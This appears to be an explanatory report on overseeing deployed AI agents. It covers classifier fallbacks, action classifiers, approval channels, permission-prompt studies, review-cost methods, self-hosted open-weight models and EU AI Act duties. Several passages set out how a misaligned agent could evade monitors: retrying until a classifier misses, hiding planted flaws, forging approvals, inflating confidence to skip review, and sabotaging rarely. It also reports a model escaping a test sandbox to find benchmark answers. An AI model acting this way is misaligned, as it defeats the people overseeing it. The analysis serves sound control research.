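When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. The classifiers screen for the dangerous subjects mentioned earlier and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic set them cautiously and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8.

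Like trusted editing, this pairs a strong model with a weaker one, but the weaker model takes over the work instead of checking and correcting it as an editor would. If a classifier stops Fable before it has produced anything, Opus answers the original request from scratch. If the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer that the user is already receiving, the fallback model continues from Fable's text, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

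The classifiers also look mainly for people who misuse the model. A request to fix a rounding error shouldn't trigger them, so Fable would write the whole patch and no second model would examine it. Opus 4.8 is the safer choice for requests that do trigger them because it is less capable. Anthropic doesn't present it as better behaved, and the company's automated assessment found similarly low levels of misaligned behavior in Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model.

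Companies that call Fable from their own software have to arrange the fallback themselves, or a flagged request comes back as a refusal. In November, Anthropic offered automatic server-side retries in beta on its own service and on one version of Claude in Google Cloud. At launch, it did not offer them on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, where the customer's software had to make the second call. AWS warns Bedrock customers that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and tells them to handle refusals as "a primary response path." An agent loop that doesn't handle refusals could stop halfway through a task.

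The customer waits longer and pays for some of the declined work. If Fable has already produced part of an answer, Anthropic charges for that part as well as for the weaker fallback model's answer. For about an hour after a single request is flagged, Anthropic's server-side fallback also tries to send the rest of that conversation straight to the weaker model.

### Automated review of actions

Claude Code's auto mode is closer to a control protocol because it examines the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks each tool call before it runs, looking for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier can only block a harmful command, not rewrite it. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, so the model that proposed the bad action also writes its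 replacement.

Anthropic built auto mode because people were tiring of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Hightower (2026), users approved 97% of prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since 97% would be the right rate if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's own study is more informative, because it found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the classifier caught 89%.

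An agent that keeps trying could still get a dangerous action past a classifier with an 89% catch rate. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* reports that the system stops and asks for a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total. If each attempt had an independent 89% chance of being blocked, an agent that made three dangerous attempts in a row would get at least one through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the classifier would probably give a repeated command the same verdict, and a well-disguised command might get through the first time.

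The classifier also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls. This keeps malicious text in a file or web page from influencing it, but withholds information that an editor would need. If a command deletes the folder "old_exports", for example, the classifier can't use an earlier listing to determine that the folder contains the only copy of last year's invoices.

Auto mode became the default on some plans in August 2026. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and on the cloud companies' services, but Anthropic planned to make it the default there within about a month and to stop charging for the classifier. Enterprise administrators could already turn it on for all their users through managed settings.

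The interruptions seem tolerable in at least one company. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineering team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. The figure comes from a vendor's success story, and we can't tell from it how many denials were correct or how many dangerous actions the classifier missed.

### Code review

Code review is the easiest place to introduce trusted editing, because work already waits there and the reviewer can see exactly what has changed. Some products enforce the wait. For example, GitHub's coding agent can push changes to its own branch but not directly to a project's default branch (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*).

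In ordinary review, unlike in trusted editing, the agent that wrote a patch often corrects it after a reviewer describes the problem. If the agent planted the flaw, it can use that description to hide the flaw better. A company could prevent this by having the trusted model or a programmer write the correction and by blocking the agent from changing the branch afterwards.

Review also takes time that agents are supposed to save. In a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that 73.9% reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 39.1% checked its work with another tool or agent. But one interviewee with a three-hour deadline described testing that the agent's code worked and shipping it without reading it. Salerno and colleagues also cite research by Gao and colleagues, who found that pull requests (proposed code changes) written partly by AI were merged faster than purely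 human ones and received fewer recorded comments.

Reviewing the finished patch also misses any harmful commands that the agent ran along the way.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

Human approval can cover such commands if each one waits for a person's decision. This protection is weaker if the agent can influence or forge that decision. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) sets three conditions for approving high-risk actions such as signing a contract. The approval must travel through a channel outside the environment where the agent runs, the agent must be unable to read or write to that channel, and the person must prove their identity separately, for example with a code on their phone.

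Mouzouni compared the published designs of four enterprise platforms with these conditions in April 2026. All four offer some form of human approval, but none met all the conditions:

- Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send a request by email, which partly satisfies the first condition. The answer then returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read.
- Salesforce's Agentforce passes difficult cases to a person within the same conversation that the agent is using.
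- Amazon Bedrock returns the user's confirmation through the same session that runs the agent. Its separate policy system can block actions from outside the agent's code, which Mouzouni considers the strongest policy isolation of the four, but it can only allow or deny and doesn't consult anyone.
- Google's Vertex AI creates and uses the confirmation in a single session, then adds the confirmed action to the model's next request.

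None of the four required separate authentication for the approval itself.

Mouzouni is proposing a rival design, so the test favors that design's features. The design exists only as a prototype, tested on eight synthetic documents, and no organisation has deployed it. The comparison also relies on public documentation, which may be incomplete or have changed since April.

For most companies, preventing forged approvals and checking the approver's identity are probably more urgent than stopping the agent from reading the answer. An agent that can write to the approval channel could approve its own request. Read access alone gives it much less power, and the agent has to learn somehow whether it may continue.

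Even with perfect separation, the approver may misunderstand the request. Suppose the invoice agent asks a finance manager to approve "rounding corrections to 120 invoices", but the command would change 12,000. The manager could approve it with a fingerprint on a separate phone, and the ledger would still be wrong. The approval message should therefore take its details from the command rather than the agent's description, preferably after a trial run that counts the affected records.

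Human approval also works only if high-risk actions are classified correctly. In Mouzouni's first test, every permission check passed, yet a sales agent received personnel and finance files because the software had mislabelled them. Similarly, if someone has classified ledger changes as routine, nobody will receive a request to approve them.

### Frequent prompts or opaque review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied how agents let users set their own limits. They started with 30 proposals, mostly research papers, and kept the 21 that described a concrete system for tool-using agents. They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

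The proposals have three recurring aims: to ask little of the user, to state the rules formally, and to enforce them with ordinary, deterministic code. Each has at least one of these aims, but none fully achieves all three.

The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the action as not requiring approval. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

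Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their products since then, and outsiders can't inspect how the approval systems work internally. Michael and Roesner looked at controls for individual users, and a company's administrators may have more options. But a customer that wants a person to approve every email should test that the setting does this, because its name may not describe what it does.

Most of the research proposals that define an adversary consider an agent that has been misled by malicious text or has made something up. Six define no adversary. This limits their use for AI control, because a system that works against honest mistakes may not work against a model that is trying to get its requests approved.

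### How people answer the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

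People check some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents paid closer attention when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. A misbehaving agent would therefore face the least scrutiny when its request looked familiar and fitted the task.

Sandboxes can also make users less attentive. Several interviewees checked less when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission there. Less scrutiny is sensible for commands that stay inside the sandbox but risky for requests that leave it, as in the ledger example.

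A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee denied several of an agent's requests during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the original refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action, such as opening a password file, or any approach that needs the password.

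The respondents came from professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to a typical company. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence, so respondents probably read less carefully than they reported.

### An experiment with 113 people

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) as evidence that people like to decide case by case. Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

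One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participant. Each member of the third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
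|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excess action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the rules group's rate of blocking excess actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's, but that difference did not remain statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

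Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was an excess action, so a "never" rule for those actions would have blocked only excess actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

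In the automated-review group, the model sent all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Flagging every excess action gave limited protection because the final decision belonged to someone inclined to approve. A company might do better to block the clearest cases outright and ask a person only about the rest.

Yan's experiment doesn't establish why the rules group approved more. People in that group received prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the prompts differed between groups. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, although the originally randomised sample gave a similar result. No real money or data was at stake, and a session took about 11 minutes.

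Yan also excluded people who worked in the software industry, whereas Salerno and colleagues studied only software practitioners. Yan's experiment therefore supports their argument about human habits more than it supports any estimate for professional programmers. An enterprise may also avoid part of the problem, because an administrator can set a "never" rule that employees can't override when the agent asks for permission.

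### What reliable oversight costs

If people can't check everything carefully, a company can try to send them only the work that most needs checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, tried it on 16 agents that answered questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

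Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. The company using the agent would accept answers above a chosen confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. A higher threshold makes the combined system more reliable but gives clinicians more work.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split 750 cases in half. They used the first 375 to find the threshold for each agent that required the least review while reaching 81% reliability, five points above the real target of 76%. They then applied the same threshold to the other 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability in those cases was at least 76%.

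They calculated the reliability of the combined system as follows:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

No clinicians reviewed cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own in the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Based on the formula, its accepted answers were about 84% accurate, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

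A hospital with 1,000 such cases a month would need 392 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5, a difference that a buyer would miss by comparing only the accuracy scores. If each review took 20 minutes, clinicians would spend about 131 hours a month on reviews with GPT-5.4 and about 99 with Sonnet 5.

The percentages are not exact minimums because many agents stated only a few distinct confidence levels, which left the available thresholds far apart. Both of these agents therefore overshot the target, with an estimated reliability of 85.6% for Sonnet's combined system and 82.8% for GPT-5.4's. GLM-5.2's result shows why the second test was necessary. With review of only 10.9% of cases, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%.

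The results also depend on how accurate the reviewers are. With its frozen threshold, GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 would if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. Tired or hurried reviewers might fall below 80.5%. A company that adopts this method should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on the result.

READY measures reliability on ordinary work, and a model acting against its user could easily defeat this review policy. The agent supplies the confidence score that determines whether a person checks its answer. The policy can catch an honest agent's mistakes when the agent reports that it is unsure, but a dishonest agent could avoid review by reporting 99% confidence.

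The test would also probably miss rare misconduct. If a model sabotaged one case in 10,000 at random, a set of 375 cases would have less than a 4% chance of including a sabotaged one. A model that misbehaved only when it had access to a real payment system might never do so in the test.

A company can reduce the first problem by reviewing some accepted answers at random, whatever their stated confidence. With 1,000 cases a month and Sonnet's threshold, checking 5% of the 704 accepted answers would add about 35 reviews, or 12 hours of work, each month. Each accepted answer that had been sabotaged would have a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer, who would still have to recognise the sabotage. Random review could expose an agent that misbehaves often, but it gives little protection against one that needs to succeed only once.

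## Which controls remain when the customer runs an open-weight model?

When a developer or cloud company hosts the model, it screens requests, can cut off a misused account, and replaces outdated classifiers. These controls add to the customer's own review of its agents' work. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to provide them itself or go without.

### Who holds the five conditions

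The developer loses all five conditions once the customer has the weights, because the customer's prompts no longer go to anyone else. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that wide distribution makes it harder for a developer to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. If the model runs inside one company's network, the developer can do none of these without that company's help.

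The customer can take over every condition. It loads the weights into an inference engine, a program that computes the model's responses to prompts. It can put a gateway in front of the engine, a server that records every request and either passes it on or refuses it.

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's full reasoning text, whereas hosted services often return only a summary. The customer can also hold back responses at the gateway and tool calls in the agent loop.

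Halting probably improves the most, because a customer that runs everything can cut off the model and kill any script it left running without involving another company. The customer can also copy the main idea of OpenAI's Control Room by having the gateway check each job's identifier and refuse all requests if the check stops working.

The model also stays the same until the customer replaces it. Vonk argues in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on the customer's own machine. A company that spent three months testing a model can therefore keep running the version it tested.

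The customer can replace any of its controls, but updating them is the weak point because its own staff have to notice when one has stopped working.

A gateway also covers only the copies behind it. An employee can download the same public weights and run them elsewhere, although this is difficult with the largest models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, the weights use the MXFP4 format, which takes about four bits per parameter. The weights alone therefore need roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. A company with that much hardware probably has engineers who can run a gateway. Unmonitored copies are more likely to be small models on ordinary computers.

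### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export-control order that took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

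Customers of the cloud companies also lost access. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke both models, and AWS announced this at 9:26 that evening, about four hours after the order arrived. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice, which covered all users in all regions. Even a company in Frankfurt that ran its own agent loop in its own AWS account could have lost its agent that night.

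The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon after.

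Both the withdrawal and the repair worked because every request had to pass through a server that Anthropic or a cloud company ran. Customers got the new classifier along with the model without installing anything.

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. A customer with a copy can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot block its use by refusing requests. A developer such as Moonshot could delete the files from its website, and a government could order other sites to do the same, but existing copies would keep working.

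The licence is not much of a substitute. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says Kimi K3's licence allows customers to modify and redistribute the model. Some large commercial users must meet extra conditions, but companies that use it only internally do not. Moonshot may therefore have no list of the companies running K3, which would make it hard even to warn them about a fault.

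The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models' growing hacking skills create a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

But the June recall also shows why some customers want a model that nobody can withdraw. Businesses that had done nothing wrong lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive security work, although it has an obvious interest in saying so. A customer that hosts its own model avoids such interruptions, but nobody else can switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous.

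### What travels with the weights

A developer can still change a model's abilities before publishing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, after noticing that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier says Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

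It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
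| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 percentage points above its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

That is a small reduction, but Moonshot had a limited aim. It told AsiaOne that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On this test, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it.

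Unlike every control described so far, filtering works without an operator, so it affects a careless company's copy as much as a careful one's. An agent that is worse at exploiting software should be somewhat less likely to break out of a sandbox. But Constantin reports that the original K3, which had a much lower score, got out of a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

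Filtering also leaves the model able to do most of the harm this kind of customer has to worry about. The invoice agent could change 12,000 invoices, send records over a permitted connection or weaken the login code without exploiting a software flaw. The general coding skills that Moonshot deliberately kept are enough for all three.

### What later training can change

Anyone with the weights can train K3.1 Pro further on new examples (fine-tuning), which could teach it some of what Moonshot left out. An agent with web access might not need this training, since it could look up security material while it works.

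Refusal training is probably easier to undo, because the model keeps the underlying ability. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that researchers found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A company has little reason to weaken its own agent's safeguards on purpose, but it could do so by accident. Researchers have found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trains a model on its old invoices should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards. It may also take on legal duties by modifying the model.

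The customer can't make up for this by inspecting how the developer trained the model. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's training and testing data as undisclosed. Published safety scores may not apply to the customer's copy if they describe the developer's hosted version. Agarwal (2026) audited K3 as hosted by Moonshot, with its filter and reasoning on, and also audited the official weights as hosted by another company, with no filter and reasoning off. The results differed materially, so a buyer needs to know which version a score describes. The difference doesn't measure the filter's effect alone, because the reasoning setting also changed.

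The second set-up also shows that renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't guarantee a filter, so the customer has to ask what the host checks.

| Safeguard | Comes with the weights? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Keep it, or train the skills back in |
| Training to refuse | Yes | Keep it, or weaken it by fine-tuning |
| Request classifiers | No | Run an open-weight classifier |
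| Monitoring across sessions | No | Analyse its own logs |
| Cutting off access | No | Refuse requests at the gateway |
| Updates from the developer | No | Download and install new versions |

### What the customer can add

An open-weight safety classifier can replace the host's request filter. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The customer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model generates reasoning about whether the text breaks the policy before it outputs a classification.

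The classifier is useful for controlling agents because the customer can change the policy without retraining it. The company with the invoice agent could write a rule about the agent itself, such as "flag any command that opens the customer database during work on rounding errors".

The classifier's hardware costs little compared with a large agent's. The smaller version fits on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on one with 80, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte cards. Delay may matter more than hardware, because the classifier writes out its reasoning, which slows every tool call it checks. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models can be too slow and expensive to check everything, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what to examine more closely.

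OpenAI also cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than one that reasons from a written policy. For either kind, scores on content moderation, which involves judging text that people post or request, are a poor guide to how often it would catch a bad database command, so the customer has to test the classifier on its own agents' logs.

It should also count errors per task, because small error rates add up over many calls. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless tool calls, and these errors are independent. A task with 40 calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). A company that found this rate too high might check only the calls that write data or leave the sandbox.

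A customer that keeps full local logs can monitor the agent across sessions. No outside company holds the records, so this avoids the dispute over retention that Anthropic had with its customers. Software could connect the weakness that the invoice agent planted on Monday with its use a week later. As with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer has to store the logs where the agent can't alter them, and somebody has to review the alerts.

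Those logs cover only one company. OpenAI can combine signals from all its hosted customers, but if 100 companies downloaded the same open model, nobody would combine their signals unless the companies agreed to share them.

Self-hosting also gives the customer access to the model's internal activity. Hosted services for closed models return text, so their customers can't build this kind of monitor at all. The simplest version is a linear probe. Engineers run the model on two sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the list of numbers, *h*, that one part of the model produces for each. They then find a set of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that best separate the two sets. While the agent works, the probe calculates a score for each token:

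score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A probe calculates a score from the model's internal numbers and raises a flag when the score is high. This takes far less computation than running the model, but the company needs good examples of the behavior it wants to catch, and staff who can tell whether the probe has learned to detect deception or merely an unusual writing style. Fine-tuning can change what the internal numbers mean, so the company would have to test the probe again after each round.

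At the 20% of computing power that OpenAI's own monitoring takes, a customer with 18 cards would need about four more.

### The case for and against self-hosting

A bank with a large security team could build most of this, and it would have more control over its agents than any hosted service offers. It could read the model's internal activity, stop a job at two levels, and keep privileged documents inside its own network.

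Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told Newsroom America that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models aren't inherently safer, citing the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own models carried out that attack, which shows that developers can lose control too, but it doesn't show that the average customer would do better.

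Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations find flaws in older software that gets little attention. In the Anthropic analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) criticise GLM-5.3's lack of meaningful safeguards but accept that defenders can benefit from its skills.

The case against self-hosting is strongest for a company that downloads a model and does nothing else. A hosted service filters requests by default, and the host may notice a stolen account, but the self-hosting company starts without either protection. Its model may also behave worse. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

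A company that runs an open-weight model itself mainly loses protection against misuse and stolen credentials, along with the chance that someone outside will notice a problem it has missed. It gives up little protection against an agent that misbehaves while doing ordinary work, because hosted filters do little about that. Hosted customers can neglect their sandboxes and logs too.

There appear to be no published figures on how many self-hosted deployments run a classifier, a gateway or any other monitor. A hosted service can count the requests its filters check, but no one receives that information from private machines, and download counts don't show what a company installed alongside the model. It is therefore unknown whether the well-defended bank or the company with no monitor is more typical.

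TechInformed cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on what an organisation should decide before giving an agent access to real data or infrastructure: who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors its behavior, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A company that runs its own model has to fill all of these roles with its own staff or contractors. If it can't, a hosted model would probably be safer.

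## Who is responsible for the controls, and can anyone verify that they run?

A company that runs its own model has to supply every control itself. Most companies instead buy agents through a chain of suppliers, each of which runs some of the controls. A control can then be missing because each company assumes another one runs it.

### One invoice agent, four companies

Suppose an integrator sells the invoice agent as a finished product. Anthropic trained the model, Amazon hosts it on Bedrock, the integrator runs the agent loop in its own AWS account, and the customer connects the agent to its ledger.

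The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of AI safeguards has separate guidance for each role in such a chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes the customer responsible for designing and enforcing controls within its own organisation. The customer is also responsible for reviewing its suppliers' audit reports, asking for evidence of their AI safeguards, and checking that they have fixed any problems that affect it.

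An integrator that runs the agent loop takes on the role of an "orchestrated service provider". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year, by assessors outside the teams that build or run the system. The evidence includes security settings and logs of the model's use. Assessors give priority to server security, the separation between customers and the service's ability to survive faults.

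Each supplier's assessment covers only that supplier's part of the chain. Amazon's assessor might confirm that Bedrock's filters work, and the integrator's might confirm that the agent loop logs every command. Neither would normally examine the ledger account that the customer set up for the agent. The guidelines tell the customer to document where each company's responsibilities begin and end, although the customer probably knows the least about the other three companies' systems.

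| Control | Who runs it | What can fall between the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests | Anthropic and Amazon | Harmful but ordinary-looking work, such as a bad ledger change |
| Review of stored traffic | Amazon | Questions go to the integrator, which holds the AWS account, while the customer knows what the agent was supposed to do |
| Agent loop and tools | Integrator | The customer may not hear about a change in what the agent can do |
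| Ledger permissions | Customer | The integrator may assume that the account is narrower than it is |
| Emergency stop | Integrator; Amazon can cut off the model | The customer may have no stop button of its own |

The customer can always stop the agent's ledger changes by disabling the account it uses. But if finance staff and overnight jobs share that account, as in the earlier ledger example, disabling it also stops their work.

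Anthropic's published conditions divide the work similarly, requiring whoever hosts a sandbox to provide its isolation and network rules. Some conditions also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Amazon limits its temporary zero-retention concession for Fable to internal use, so a bank that built its own agent might qualify, but an integrator selling the same agent to the bank would not.

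### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns legal duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. In the example, the integrator is the provider and the customer is the deployer.

The duties on logging, oversight and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for recruitment and credit scoring, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that corrects invoices probably isn't high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the customer gave it a different job.

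The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Article 16, as worded in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes, sets out the deployer's duties. The customer must:

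- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- give responsibility for oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe;
- suspend the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk.

Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

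After the sale, the provider has to monitor the system too. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But the article says only that deployers "may" provide this data. If the product runs entirely on customers' machines, the provider depends on what they agree to send, so it needs to settle this in the contract.

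Covering only logs under a company's control could also leave gaps. If a company that rents out sandboxes holds the invoice agent's network records, they may be outside the control of both the integrator and the customer. A contract could fix this by giving the integrator or the customer the right to retrieve and keep the records.

Even complete logs may not prove that anyone supervised the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't show whether people oversaw the system. For example, a log might record that a manager approved a payment but not what the manager saw before approving it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence that names the reviewer and shows what the reviewer may decide. It also recommends evidence of what triggers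 an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason the EU gave was that technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

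| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers | In force |
| Manage systemic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | Model developers | In force |
| Build in logging | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep logs, oversee and monitor | Deployers of high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
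| Monitor after sale | Providers of high-risk systems | Appears to be in force, but has little effect until the other high-risk rules start |

The last row is awkward because Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The Act's general start date has passed (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives it as 2 August 2026), but the provider would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

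A high-risk product already on the market when the new rules start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Agent products change often, so how long they stay exempt depends on whether a new model or set of tools counts as a significant change.

The developer's duties are further along, since rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Signatories commit to monitoring their most advanced models after release and tracking serious incidents, according to the part of the code reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also recognise that the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten,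 or fragmented".

The developer therefore has a duty to monitor, but customers hold much of the evidence and don't yet have to keep it. Some companies don't want developers to collect more. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that model-level monitoring can create privacy problems and conflict with rules for highly regulated customers. It proposes that developers investigate reports from system providers and deployers instead. That would protect privacy, but developers would miss any problem that the customer had missed.

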